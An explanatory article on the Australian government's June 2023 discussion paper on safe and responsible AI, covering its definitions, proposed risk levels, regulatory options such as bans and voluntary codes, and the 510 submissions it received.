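# Ed Husic and the June 2023 discussion paper "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia"

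## Why the paper was written and how Husic launched it

On 1 June 2023 Ed Husic, then Australia's Minister for Industry and Science, launched the discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) in Canberra. The government used the 42-page paper, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, to ask the public whether the country's laws were adequate for artificial intelligence (AI). Its 20 questions ranged from how to define AI to whether the law should ban some high-risk uses outright.

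Husic, a Labor politician, was a minister for the department in Anthony Albanese's government from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025. His portfolio covered industry policy and the national science agency, CSIRO. Other ministers were responsible for much of the law that bears on AI, including the Attorney-General for privacy and copyright and the Minister for Communications for online safety. This may be why the department promised only that feedback would "inform consideration across government on appropriate responses", a line the law firm Cornwalls singled out in *Mind the Gap* (2023).

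A discussion paper is a government document that sets out a problem and possible responses and invites comment. It does not commit the government to any of those responses. A minister who publishes one can later legislate, issue voluntary guidance or take no further action.

### Australia's position in early 2023

Australia had no AI statute, but it had the AI Ethics Principles, eight principles for organisations that design, build or use AI systems. They were voluntary for both businesses and governments, according to The Daily Aus' *A ban on ‘high-risk’ artificial intelligence is being considered in Australia*. According to Mellis and Thomas's *An AI balancing act* (2023), the federal government introduced them on 7 November 2019 and kept them consistent with the recommendation on AI of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In his launch release, *Safe and responsible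 AI*, Husic credited "Labor's advocacy" for making Australia one of the first countries with such principles, although a Coalition government introduced them while Labor was in opposition.

That Coalition government had also begun to consider binding rules. An earlier issues paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation*, covered the regulation of AI and automated decision-making, the use of software to make or help make decisions about people. It contains the phrase "safe and responsible development and deployment", which is close to the title Husic's department later chose.

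After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI went from a specialist subject to a popular one. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a system that learns from vast quantities of text to produce more of it. It is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. Within months, a regional Australian mayor said he might sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he had been imprisoned for bribery. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, warned that predators could automate child grooming. Julian Hill, a Labor member of parliament, wanted a new Australian AI Commission. The Guardian's *Australia considers ban on ‘high-risk’ uses of AI* (2023) includes all three as background to the launch.

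Husic's first step was to ask scientists. Information Age's *Govt prepared to step in with AI regulation* includes the remark "Better to think ahead and get it right that way" and reports that Husic was waiting for advice on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council, a body of senior scientists that advises the government.

### The report on generative AI

The council commissioned that advice in February 2023, at Husic's request, and received it by March. *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) had four professors as lead authors. The Australian Council of Learned Academies convened the work with the academies of science, humanities, and technological sciences and engineering. According to ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making whose members took part, the report had 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers.

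They had to answer two questions. The first was what opportunities and risks large language models and multimodal foundation models, which handle images or sound as well as text, would bring over two, five and ten years. The second was what strategies other advanced economies had adopted since ChatGPT appeared.

The summary in the Australian Council of Learned Academies' *Rapid Response Information Report* describes it as "almost impossible" to predict opportunities accurately over a decade, given the speed of innovation, the amount of investment and how little technical information companies disclosed. The academics thought the known risks were clearer, but expected new categories of risk that would be hard to foresee. Their caution was reasonable, since they were writing in the weeks when OpenAI released GPT-4 (14 March) and the Chinese company Baidu released Ernie Bot (16 March). Their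 uncertainty also gave the government a scientific reason to prefer rules that could change.

A few large companies, mostly American, controlled the resources for generative AI, and the academics judged this a potential risk to Australia. They found that the country had some strength in computer vision and robotics, but called its capacity in large language models "relatively weak". They also warned that someone could use AI to flood a parliamentary consultation with submissions and so mislead the government about public opinion.

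Husic's release presented the report as "a scientific basis for discussions". Some of its examples, such as using AI to consolidate patient data and optimise engineering designs, also appear in the discussion paper. The discussion paper was much broader, though, because it also covered AI that isn't generative.

### What the department counted as AI

The department defined AI as "an engineered system that generates predictive outputs", such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions. People set the objectives or parameters, and the system produces its outputs "without explicit programming", with varying levels of automation. The department described machine learning as patterns that algorithms derive from training data and that can be used to make predictions or decisions about new data. The economist Ian McAuley, who thought the prose "could do with an AI edit", reproduced both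 definitions in *Artificial intelligence and public policy*.

The phrase "without explicit programming" in the department's definition of AI leaves out software that follows rules a person has written. Such software had caused the best-known Australian disaster in the field, Robodebt. Under this federal government scheme, computers averaged people's annual income to calculate welfare debts, and the government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money that many did not owe. Read literally, the definition would not cover Robodebt, because this averaging is a fixed rule written by people.

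The department partly protected itself by also considering, where relevant, automated decision-making that might involve no AI, as Cornwalls reported. Its account of AI techniques ranged from "simple rules-based algorithms" to neural networks, which is hard to reconcile with its own formal definition. The inconsistency did little harm in a consultation, because people could comment on Robodebt-like systems anyway. It would matter a great deal in a statute, where a definition decides who has to comply. The department made its definitions the subject of the first consultation question.

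The paper did not cover AI's effects on the labour market, national security or intellectual property. It also excluded purely military uses, but not technology with both military and civilian uses.

### Existing law and its possible gaps

Australian law is mostly technology-neutral. The Human Technology Institute (2023), a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, explained that legal obligations therefore already apply to AI, whether or not legislators had it in mind. For example, the law against deceiving customers applies whether a company uses an algorithm or a brochure.

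Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) has the fullest list of the laws the department named: privacy, consumer, competition, copyright, corporations, online safety, discrimination, administrative and criminal law, plus the common law of torts and contracts. Therapeutic goods, food, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services also have their own rules. For instance, software that works as a medical device falls under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989.

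Some of these laws had already had an effect. The hotel booking site Trivago paid penalties after its algorithm misled consumers into thinking they were seeing the cheapest rates. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, breached privacy law by scraping Australians' biometric data from the internet without telling them. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner order the removal of child sexual exploitation material and of intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated images.

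In January 2023 the government announced that it would legislate to give the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, powers against misinformation, but Parliament had passed no such law by June. *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, correctly describes these powers as a proposal. Gizmodo Australia wrongly reported that the regulator had received them in January.

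The department was much less definite about gaps in the law than about existing law. It did not attempt a full legal analysis, and in its second question it asked the public which risks the law failed to cover. It did identify areas where reform was under way or possible. A review of the Privacy Act 1988 had proposed that organisations disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The department also worried that firms with large data sets could keep competitors out of the market, and that biased systems could favour men in recruitment or target racial minorities.

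Husic was blunter with reporters and acknowledged gaps in copyright, privacy and consumer protection, according to Rappler's *Australia says tougher laws needed artificial intelligence*. The consultation excluded intellectual property, even though the department listed copyright among the relevant laws and Husic named it as a gap.

### The foreign comparison

The department then looked abroad and saw "a developing international direction towards a risk-based approach", in which the obligations on an AI system grow with the harm it could do. The European Union had the most ambitious plan, a bill called the AI Act that would sort AI uses by risk and prohibit some. The United States had a voluntary risk management framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology. Canada graded obligations by risk for most of its government agencies, New Zealand had a risk-based scheme for government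 use, and Singapore relied on voluntary measures.

Mellis and Thomas noticed that several of these governments had started with their own use of AI. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all set rules or standards for public bodies that did not apply to private companies. The two lawyers thought this order was sensible because government depends so heavily on public trust.

The department gave economic reasons for Australia to consider AI rules in places such as Singapore and the European Union. It called Australia a "relatively small open economy", which buys most of its AI from overseas and could lose access to some of it, or burden its own exporters, if its rules differed too much from those elsewhere. Husic put more weight on local choice. In an interview with Brandon How, in *Australia should be an AI regulation world leader*, he counted "probably a dozen different laws" that already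 dealt with AI in some way and hoped to build a model that other countries could use. These aims can conflict, since matching trading partners' rules leaves Australia less freedom to develop its own model.

### The launch and the talk of a ban

In the release of 1 June, Husic called the safe and responsible use of AI "a balancing act" and said that every country was struggling with it. He cited new antibiotics against superbugs and the prevention of online fraud as benefits, but said there was also a need for "appropriate safeguards", which he did not specify. The stated aim was "to build trust and public confidence". The department also gave an economic reason for this aim, reporting that Australians' low trust in AI held back adoption.

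In the week of the launch, prominent AI scientists and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The breakfast television host David Koch opened his interview with Husic by raising it. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic talked instead about ChatGPT, Robodebt and faster cancer diagnosis, with "a person at the other end" to take the patient through treatment. These concerns are more immediate and ordinary than extinction, and they match the paper's.

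Most headlines were about bans. Before the launch, The Guardian published a story with a headline about a possible ban on "high-risk" uses "such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias". Neither example fits the paper well, because the department listed deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and bias as harms. Its examples of activities to ban were social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and some facial recognition. Bias is also a defect of a system, so a legislature can hardly ban it as it would a use.

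At the press conference, a reporter asked whether the government was considering a ban in some circumstances. Husic replied that it would examine one where there was a "clear high risk", according to AAP's *Australia considers ban on high risk AI technology*. He added that if the public called for action "in very loud terms", the government wanted "those options on the table". Headlines with "considers" were only just accurate, because Husic named no technology and made even the consideration depend on the risk and on public demand. Rappler went further and reported that Australia "planned to regulate" AI, possibly with a ban on deepfakes. The discussion paper contained no such plan, though Husic had partly encouraged this reading by telling Koch that the government was "reshaping some of our laws".

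The Coalition opposition welcomed both papers in a joint media release the same morning, *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023). Its spokespeople said government likely had a role in reducing risks and asked that the benefits be given due weight.

Two budget figures were reported around the launch. Husic's release gave $41 million, which went to the National AI Centre and to Responsible AI Adopt, a new program for smaller businesses. iTnews' *Federal govt opens submissions over safe use of AI* repeated that figure, but iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* gave $101.2 million for "responsible AI" from the same 2023–24 budget. The budget put quantum technology and AI into one package of $101.2 million, and the $41 million is most likely the AI share. If so, the larger figure is real but mislabelled, and $41 million is the one to use for AI. Either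 way, the money went to industry programs, and none of it funded a regulator.

Later in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Australia and met Husic, who asked him to let Australian researchers study the company's models, particularly before new releases. Husic said in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business* that Altman had agreed. He told Aiken that he wanted "modern laws for modern technology" and was trying neither to be "an evangelist" nor to "catastrophise". He said the government was exploring labels on AI-generated material as a safeguard. When Aiken asked how soon regulation would come, Husic said he hoped to shape a response as quickly as possible but would not give "an artificial or arbitrary time frame". In *Husic wants AI regulation ‘fit for Australian purpose’*, he insisted to How that Australia's rules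 should suit Australia, even as Europe legislated first.

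## The options in the paper, from voluntary codes to bans

Husic had not decided what form Australian rules should take, and his department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also left the choice open. Its web page inviting comments, *Responsible AI Australia have your say*, divides the options into voluntary approaches, such as tools and principles, and enforceable ones, such as laws and mandatory standards. The government could use either or both. The discussion paper calls all of these "governance", as Cornwalls pointed out, so a "governance measure" in the paper may have no legal force.

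### The range of instruments

Mellis and Thomas list 13 instruments from the paper. The department placed these on a scale from voluntary to regulatory. A risk management approach could guide the use of any of them.

At the binding end of the scale, Parliament could pass an AI act or amend existing laws. Organisations would then know their obligations and the penalties for breaching them, and that certainty supports public trust. But legislation is slow to change, and a poorly suited law could add to the regulatory burden, stifle innovation or cut Australia off from overseas advances.

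Under self-regulation, an industry writes its own code of conduct or testing scheme, as in Singapore, where companies could test their systems with a standard tool called AI Verify. Industry can write a code quickly and change it easily, but a company can also ignore it. Co-regulation is a compromise in which industry drafts the code within a framework set by Parliament, and the law sets the penalties.

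The government could also issue principles for existing regulators on when and how to deal with AI in their own sectors. Such principles make regulators more consistent and suit many contexts. But companies have to work out for themselves what a broadly worded outcome requires, and a small firm may not have the staff to do so. The United Kingdom proposed to start with non-statutory principles and give them legal backing later, so an instrument can become more binding over time.

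Experts agree on technical standards by consensus, and a legislature can later make these compulsory too. Standards help systems work together and make trade easier. Assurance means testing AI systems against such standards, for instance by checking the quality of the data behind a system. An organisation can do this itself or bring in a third party. "By-design" measures apply while developers are still building the system.

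Several other options would not restrict anyone. In a regulatory sandbox, companies experiment with AI in a controlled environment. Regulators can share information so that a business doesn't face conflicting demands, and advisory bodies can help companies, as the National AI Centre's Responsible AI Network already did. The department also included educating the public, publishing policies on the government's own use of AI, and telling people when they are dealing with AI. Mellis and Thomas expected the government to choose a mixture of options.

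The scale measures legal force, not strictness. A compulsory notice might require only a single line on a company's website, while a demanding voluntary standard could take months of work. A ban is the only one of the 13 options that stops a use altogether.

### The 20 questions

The department sorted its questions into six groups. One question was about definitions, and three were about gaps: which risks existing law did not cover, what the government could do without regulating, and how agencies should coordinate. One was about foreign measures worth adapting. Six questions on "target areas" covered differences between public and private use, the government's own practice, general versus technology-specific solutions, transparency, bans and public trust. Two were about the trade effects of bans and Australia's arrangements for testing and certifying products. The remaining seven were about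 the risk-based approach.

That last group makes up more than a third of the consultation questions. The lawyer James North, in *Calculated risk* (2023), saw the number of questions as one sign that Australia would probably adopt a risk-based model. Sidley also said the department favoured this model. Respondents could still reject it, because question 14 asked whether they supported a risk-based approach and whether there was a better one.

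### What the department asked about bans

In question 10, the department asked whether Australia should ban any high-risk AI applications or technologies completely, what criteria should identify them, and in which contexts a ban should apply. In question 12, it asked how banning high-risk activities would affect the technology sector and trade, giving social scoring and facial recognition "in certain circumstances" as examples.

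Neither question 10 nor question 12 contains a proposal. Question 10 could properly be answered "none", and question 12 is about the effects of a ban that nobody had yet drafted. The examples of bans came largely from Europe, where the draft AI Act would prohibit social scoring and some real-time biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other physical features as they pass). According to HSF Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023), the European draft would also prohibit systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Mellis and Thomas give a much narrower example, the bans on ChatGPT in education that several jurisdictions were introducing.

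The words "applications or technologies" in question 10 allow for two different kinds of law. A ban on facial recognition as a technology would stop people unlocking their phones with their faces, while a ban on an application could stop an employer using the same technology to watch its staff. *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Discussion Paper* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023) summarised a law of the second kind that the Human Technology Institute had already drafted. It would require an impact assessment for each use of facial recognition and prohibit uses rated high-risk, with exceptions for academic research, some police and security work, and uses that a regulator found justified under human rights law, such as a blind person using a tool that reads the emotions of people nearby.

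Question 12 was limited to a ban's effects on the technology sector and trade, so anyone who wanted to argue that a ban would protect people had to do so elsewhere, for example under question 2, on risks not covered by existing regulation. The effect on trade is hard to predict because it depends on what a ban covers. If Australia banned only what the European Union banned, exporters to Europe would lose little, since they couldn't sell those systems there anyway. Exporters to countries without such a ban would lose sales only if the Australian law covered development as well as use, and the department did not specify whether it would.

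The discussion paper also uses the term "high-risk" inconsistently. Questions 10 and 12 use it for applications that Australia might prohibit, while Attachment C, the draft risk scheme at the end of the paper, uses it for applications that organisations could continue under strict conditions, such as surgical robots. According to Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, the department considered it a benefit of the scheme that organisations could use AI in high-risk settings if they could justify and explain the risks and costs.

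The European draft put prohibited systems in a separate level, "unacceptable" risk. Attachment C had no such level, which North called a key difference between the schemes, so nobody could use it to answer question 10. Social scoring by a government would affect a whole society, so Attachment C would put it on the same level as a surgical robot and require an audit instead of a ban. The two differ mainly in their purpose and in whether the people affected have agreed, and the three levels measure neither. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) changed the phrase to "legitimate, but high-risk settings", which at least separates permitted uses from candidates for a ban.

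### Attachment C and its three levels

The department called Attachment C a possible draft. HSF Kramer traced it to the European AI Act and to Canada's directive on automated decision-making. Under it, an organisation would first assess the risk of its planned use of AI and then meet the requirements for that level of risk. If the government made the scheme compulsory, it would be ex-ante regulation, which organisations must comply with before harm occurs.

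| Level | Test | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor impacts that are limited, reversible or brief | Chess computers, spam filters, shopping recommendations, chatbots that direct customers to service options |
| Medium | High impacts that are ongoing and difficult to reverse | Initial credit checks for business loans, generative AI that assesses students and teachers, chatbots that direct people to emergency services, software for hiring and evaluating employees |
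| High | Very high impacts that are systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, safety-related car components, self-driving cars that make decisions in real time |

The risk level depends on how large an impact is, how far it spreads, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. Each use of a technology is rated separately, so a chatbot is low-risk when it helps a shopper and medium-risk when it directs someone to an ambulance. Sidley thought that even a low-risk chatbot could become high-risk in a medical setting.

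The definitions of the risk levels leave some impacts unclassified. A severe but brief impact is too serious for the low level and too short for the medium one, and it reaches the high level only if it is also systemic or irreversible. Reversibility can also be a misleading test. Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023), in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, gave the example of a person who loses a welfare payment. The government can restore the money, but by then the person may have missed a rent payment and become homeless.

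Once an organisation had chosen a level, the requirements would work as follows:

- **Impact assessment.** A basic self-assessment is enough at the low level. The medium level requires a comprehensive one specific to the system, and at the high level external experts review the assessment.
- **Notice.** Organisations tell people when they use AI in ways that may materially affect them. Mallesons lists plain-language notices among the medium-level requirements.
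- **Human oversight.** The medium level requires "meaningful points of human involvement". For certain high-risk decisions, a person may have to sign off, depending on how complex and risky the decision is.
- **Explanation.** A general explanation of the system is enough at the low level, while at the high level the organisation publishes how the system works.
- **Training.** Low-risk systems require training for users, and medium-risk systems require training that recurs. Organisations might also have to name employees responsible for overseeing the AI.
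- **Monitoring and documentation.** These are internal at the low level and more frequent at the medium level. At the high level they include external audits.

Some of these would be hard to carry out. The department conceded that human oversight could be too burdensome where a system makes very large numbers of decisions, which is often why such systems are bought. North doubted whether developers could truly explain the decisions of more advanced systems. He also noted that the department had not specified whether an impact assessment must cover human rights, and that a separate review had already proposed privacy impact assessments for activities with high privacy risks. One system might therefore need two assessments. In question 18, the department had already asked how to fit the scheme into existing processes and avoid duplication.

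### Software that screens job applicants

Recruitment is a useful test of the levels because it was already a common use of AI. *Will AI decide if you get your next job?*, a December 2022 article, cites a survey by researchers at Monash University and the Diversity Council of Australia in which one in three Australian organisations had recently used AI in recruitment. It also describes such tools as "high risk" because they could lock disadvantaged groups out of work.

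Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A small employer uses it for one vacancy, and a manager still reads every application. If the software ranks someone too low, the manager can quickly correct the mistake. The impact is minor, limited and reversible, so this use fits the low level. The employer would complete a basic self-assessment, train the manager and keep internal records.

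A large employer then uses the same software for all its vacancies, and nobody reads the applications that it ranks lowest. Rejected applicants don't learn why they failed, and once the employer has hired someone else it can't easily undo the decision. This use fits the medium level, where the department also put hiring software. The employer would now have to make a fuller assessment, notify applicants, involve a person at meaningful points and monitor the results more often.

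Finally, hundreds of employers buy the software. If it undervalues applicants with career breaks, it will do so at all of them, and some applicants may be unable to find work in their field. That impact is systemic, and it may be irreversible for people who never get to start their careers. The use now meets the test for the high level, which involves external review and audits. But each employer sees only its own vacancies and could honestly classify its use as medium. Only the seller or a regulator can see that the impact is systemic.

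The European Union avoided this uncertainty by listing high-risk uses by name. The Australian Government's summary of that list in its interim response included systems for "recruiting people", and HSF Kramer gave the example of a tool that scans CVs and ranks applicants. The large employer's software would therefore be high-risk in Europe and medium-risk in Australia. The gap is somewhat smaller than the labels suggest, since each is one step below the top of its own scheme. But the requirements did differ, because Europe planned rigorous quality checks for these systems before and after deployment, whereas Attachment C kept external review for its high level. An Australian parliamentary committee later proposed classing recruitment and other employment uses as high-risk too, according to iTnews' *HR uses of AI may be classified "high-risk" in Australia*.

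The weakness of a list is that it treats a small employer filling one vacancy the same as a national hiring system. Attachment C distinguishes between the two better, but it leaves out how likely the harm is.

If two employers each screen 10,000 applicants, one with software that unfairly rejects 5% of them and the other with software that unfairly rejects 0.1%, the first wrongs 500 people and the second 10. Both employers are still on the medium level with the same requirements, because each rejected person suffers much the same harm, which is ongoing and difficult to reverse. Training data can cause such differences in error rates. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* describes an Amazon recruitment tool that systematically discriminated against women for technical jobs because most of the résumés used to train it came from men.

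Davis and colleagues argued that a risk level should depend on both severity and likelihood. They considered a harm that is only severe, or only likely, to be serious, but less so than one that is both. The department's simpler test is defensible, because an outsider can judge severity more easily from the use alone. Before anyone has used a system, its error rate may be a guess, and a company that wants a lower risk level has a reason to guess low.

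The department's examples, however, seem to depend on an unstated judgment about likelihood. Most journeys in a self-driving car end safely, so the car belongs on the high level only if the test considers the worst plausible outcome. By that standard hiring software belongs there too, because its worst plausible outcome is the systematic exclusion of a whole group from an occupation. The department may have considered that outcome less likely than a crash, or less grave than a death, but respondents could not tell which. A scheme based on severity therefore needs at least a rule about which outcomes to consider. It also needs a way to revise the level once there are real results. ATSE, the national academy of technological sciences and engineering, made a similar recommendation to check risk categories against real-world outcomes.

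### General-purpose AI

Assigning a system to a risk level requires knowing what it is for. A large language model can play chess, mark essays and rank job applicants, which would put it on two levels at once, and its developer did not choose most of these uses. In question 19, the department asked how a risk-based approach might apply to such general-purpose models.

One answer is to classify each use instead of the model. An employer who pastes résumés into a chatbot and asks for a ranking would then be on the medium level, like an employer with specialised software. But the chatbot user knows almost nothing about how the developer trained the model and may not realise that the rules apply. North also saw a problem with many products running on the same underlying model, because their owners might each have to assess it and reach inconsistent results.

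The alternative is to classify the model itself, but it is unclear which use should determine its risk level. If the most dangerous use counts, every capable model is high-risk, even when someone uses it to write a birthday poem. If the intended use counts, a developer can keep its model at the low level by describing it as a general assistant.

McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023), in the Gradient Institute's submission, explained how the risks of narrow and general systems differ. A narrow system can cause harm only within its task, so a program that detects credit card fraud will never recommend a dangerous diet. A large general model can acquire abilities during training that its developer neither planned nor noticed, including harmful ones such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. The risk then exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model, so a scheme that starts with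 the use comes too late.

By mid-2023, European legislators had added rules for AI models themselves to the draft AI Act. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, register their models and disclose information about copyrighted training material. A year later, the Australian government proposed a separate high-risk category for advanced general-purpose models, as Johnson Winter Slattery (2024) reported.

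### Who would have to comply

In question 20, the last in the paper, the department asked whether the risk-based approach should be voluntary or compulsory. It also asked whether the approach should apply to public organisations, private ones or both, and to developers (who build AI systems), deployers (who put them to use) or both. These choices allow 18 possible schemes, which range from a voluntary checklist for federal agencies to a law covering every organisation in the country that builds or uses AI.

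The choice between voluntary and compulsory rules matters most for the self-assessments. An organisation that classifies its own system can save money by choosing a lower risk level, and under a voluntary scheme it can also choose the right level and then ignore the requirements. Weatherall and colleagues say the "or what?" is missing, because companies need to expect some consequence if they fail to reduce a risk. Compulsory rules would create that consequence only if a regulator had the power and staff to check the assessments.

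One argument for treating public bodies more strictly is that a person can apply to another employer but can't choose another welfare agency. The argument is weaker for job screening, because a government department and a bank may use the same software on the same kinds of applicants, and the harm to someone it unfairly rejects is the same.

The split between developers and deployers is the hardest to settle, partly because one organisation can be both. Davis and colleagues wanted responsibility to fall on whoever has the knowledge and influence to control a particular risk. That means dividing the duties for job-screening software, because the developer can test whether it ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but only the employer can make sure someone reads the applications the software rejects.

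## The consultation and its 510 submissions

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the consultation on 1 June 2023 and later extended the closing date from 26 July to 4 August. It received 510 written submissions.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page reports 448 public submissions, although it lists only 447. The public submissions were online by 22 September, according to the Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). The rest, about one in eight of the 510, were private, so outsiders can't compare them with the government's account of them.

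### Who responded

Roughly 100 of the 510 submissions came from people writing in a personal capacity, the largest group according to the Australian Government's January 2024 interim response to the consultation. The rest came from industry bodies, universities, advocacy groups, law firms, health and care organisations and government agencies. Officials also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

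The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the share of submissions from individuals as "showing that citizens care about safe and responsible AI". Roughly 100 submissions from a country of 26 million people can't show that. Husic went further in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, writing that the consultation had made clear that Australians wanted stronger protections. In iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, he said the government had heard this "loud and clear".

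A consultation can't measure how common an opinion is, because respondents choose themselves. Someone with a grievance, a product to sell or a research career in the subject has a reason to write, while a shop owner who is content with the law does not. A consultation is useful for collecting arguments and learning what organised interests want, and for that purpose one well-argued submission can be worth more than 50 that repeat each other.

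Surveys suggest Husic was probably right about the public. Davis and colleagues, at the Human Technology Institute, cited research by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG in which only 35% of Australians thought current safeguards were adequate. Respondents also preferred government regulation to industry self-regulation.

Some respondents submitted their own polls. Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) includes a poll of 1,502 adults in which 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes. In research by the Consumer Policy Research Centre (2023), a consumer think tank, 81% agreed that regulators should be able to ban data practices that cause harm. These polls are less useful here because neither was about AI as such, and the second asked about practices already assumed to cause harm, which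 makes it hard to disagree.

### The government's summary

In its interim response, the Australian Government reported that almost all respondents called on it to prevent, reduce and respond to the harms of AI. They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. There was also "consensus" on a risk-based approach, but not on whether risk assessments should be voluntary or who should do them, the organisation or an outsider. Many respondents wanted to leave low-risk uses such as parcel screening alone.

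Respondents disagreed mainly over what form the law should take. Industry groups preferred strengthening existing laws through amendments or guidance. Consumers and academics more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI act, adapted to Australia. Submissions identified at least ten existing legislative frameworks that might need changes. For example, it was unclear whether someone who makes a deepfake can be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct. Respondents also raised copyright and cyber security, although both were outside the paper's scope.

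The suggested bans covered behavioural manipulation, social scoring and real-time, widescale facial recognition. All three resemble prohibitions already in the European draft, so on this point the summary contained little that the government couldn't have found there. Some of the submissions were more original than the summary.

Respondents thought risk levels would give businesses certainty and spare most of them unnecessary costs. But they doubted that anyone could reliably predict and measure the risks, especially those of general-purpose models. They also expected organisations to underestimate risk when they assessed themselves, and pointed out that Australia had no regulator to run such a scheme.

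The summary's main weakness is its lack of numbers. It gives almost none, so "many" could mean 50 submissions or 250. HSF Kramer (2023), a law firm that had made its own submission, compared a sample of submissions and also found general support for a risk-based approach. This is only modest confirmation because the sample leaned towards large companies and research bodies.

### Old laws or an AI act

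The *Discussion Paper* from Insurtech Australia, an association of insurance technology companies, sets out the industry case in detail. The association wanted a review of the gaps in existing law, after which each sector's regulator would deal with AI, as the United Kingdom proposed. It argued that a single law for all sectors would be rigid, overlap with rules that insurers already follow and need constant updating.

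The association conceded that sector regulators might struggle to treat a general-purpose model consistently, and that existing law mostly helps consumers after they have been harmed. It also noted that no law requires developers to check the quality of training data. Yet it would leave that gap open, because it opposed legislation on the development of AI, which it said would "likely stifle innovation".

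Some academics did not want an AI act. UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission by five researchers at UNSW Sydney, recommends adapting existing laws, as Switzerland does. The researchers disclosed that one of the two research groups behind it receives money from Google, though their proposals for bans and stricter privacy law would not obviously benefit the company.

They argued that the harms people associate with AI rarely come from one kind of technology. Robodebt used explicit programming, and an organisation can discriminate using ordinary statistics or a stereotype. An AI act would cover neither. They compared the problem with human cloning, where Australia prohibited particular techniques, whereas a ban on human clones as such would have covered identical twins.

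The researchers also showed how much the old laws needed to change. They listed 18 federal acts and regulations that allow computer programs to make official decisions. In some cases the law requires a certificate that the computer is "functioning correctly", which makes little sense for an AI system whose designers expect it to be wrong some of the time. Under discrimination law, a company can avoid direct discrimination by deleting a variable such as sex from its data, but then it can't test whether its system disadvantages women.

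In *Regulation of (generative) AI requires continuous oversight*, three researchers from AustLII, a free online library of Australian law, proposed extending the definition of "AI" to any system that "achieves a similar result by other means" (Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung, 2023). An AI act could then cover Robodebt.

Insurtech Australia feared that a loose definition of AI would include logistic regression, a statistical method that banks and insurers have used for decades. Greenleaf and colleagues replied, in effect, that whether a rule applies should depend on risk, whatever the programming method. Software that helps a diner choose from a menu may be AI, but it doesn't need regulation. According to a summary of the AustLII submission, their "AI Framework Act" would at first cover only the most dangerous applications. The law might still apply to an insurer's old statistical model, but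 this seems right, since an unfair refusal of cover does the same damage whichever method produced it.

The Consumer Policy Research Centre also wanted to fix general laws first, which puts it on the industry side of the government's division, but "strengthening existing laws" could mean either minimal or demanding changes. Insurtech Australia asked for "light-touch" changes, while the centre asked for a ban on unfair trading, a general duty to sell safe products and penalties for companies that breach consumer guarantees. The centre gave the hypothetical example of a supermarket whose AI charges higher prices to people on very low incomes because they rarely shop online elsewhere, which would be legal in Australia. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI under a 1930s prohibition on unfair practices.

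Davis and colleagues wanted the government to first carry out the reforms that earlier inquiries had recommended and look for gaps in the law. A framework act, an AI Commissioner to advise regulators and an assurance scheme for private companies would then support this work. They argued that Australians should get protections equal to Europeans', but that Parliament should not copy the text or structure of the European act.

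Weatherall and colleagues, at the research centre ADM+S, explained why copying the European act would work badly in Australia. The act relies on a network of standards bodies and certifiers that Australia lacks. It also works alongside other laws that let people seek remedies, whereas some harms from AI have no legal remedy in Australia. Without similar laws, an Australian AI act would require companies to look for risks but leave some victims with nobody to sue.

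This is the best argument for repairing the old laws, and it is compatible with an AI act. The main drawback is that repairs can take a long time. The Consumer Policy Research Centre noted that Australia identified the danger of button batteries to small children more than a decade before 2023, but mandatory safety standards took effect only in 2022. An act could also take years, but it would at least make somebody responsible for general-purpose AI across all sectors.

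### Voluntary codes and binding rules

The debate about voluntary rules had better evidence, because Australia had already tried them on digital platforms. Reset.Tech Australia, which campaigns against digital threats to democracy, pointed to the voluntary code on misinformation. Eight companies had signed it, but not Telegram or BitChute, both known channels for misinformation.

Reset.Tech Australia's other example was co-regulation under the Online Safety Act, where industry drafted codes for the eSafety Commissioner to approve. The Commissioner sent the first drafts back for improvement, then accepted six codes and rejected two. Reset.Tech Australia concluded that regulators should write the rules themselves. The example only partly supports this, because although the process was slow and the first drafts were weak, the Commissioner had the power to reject them, which a purely voluntary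 code would not provide.

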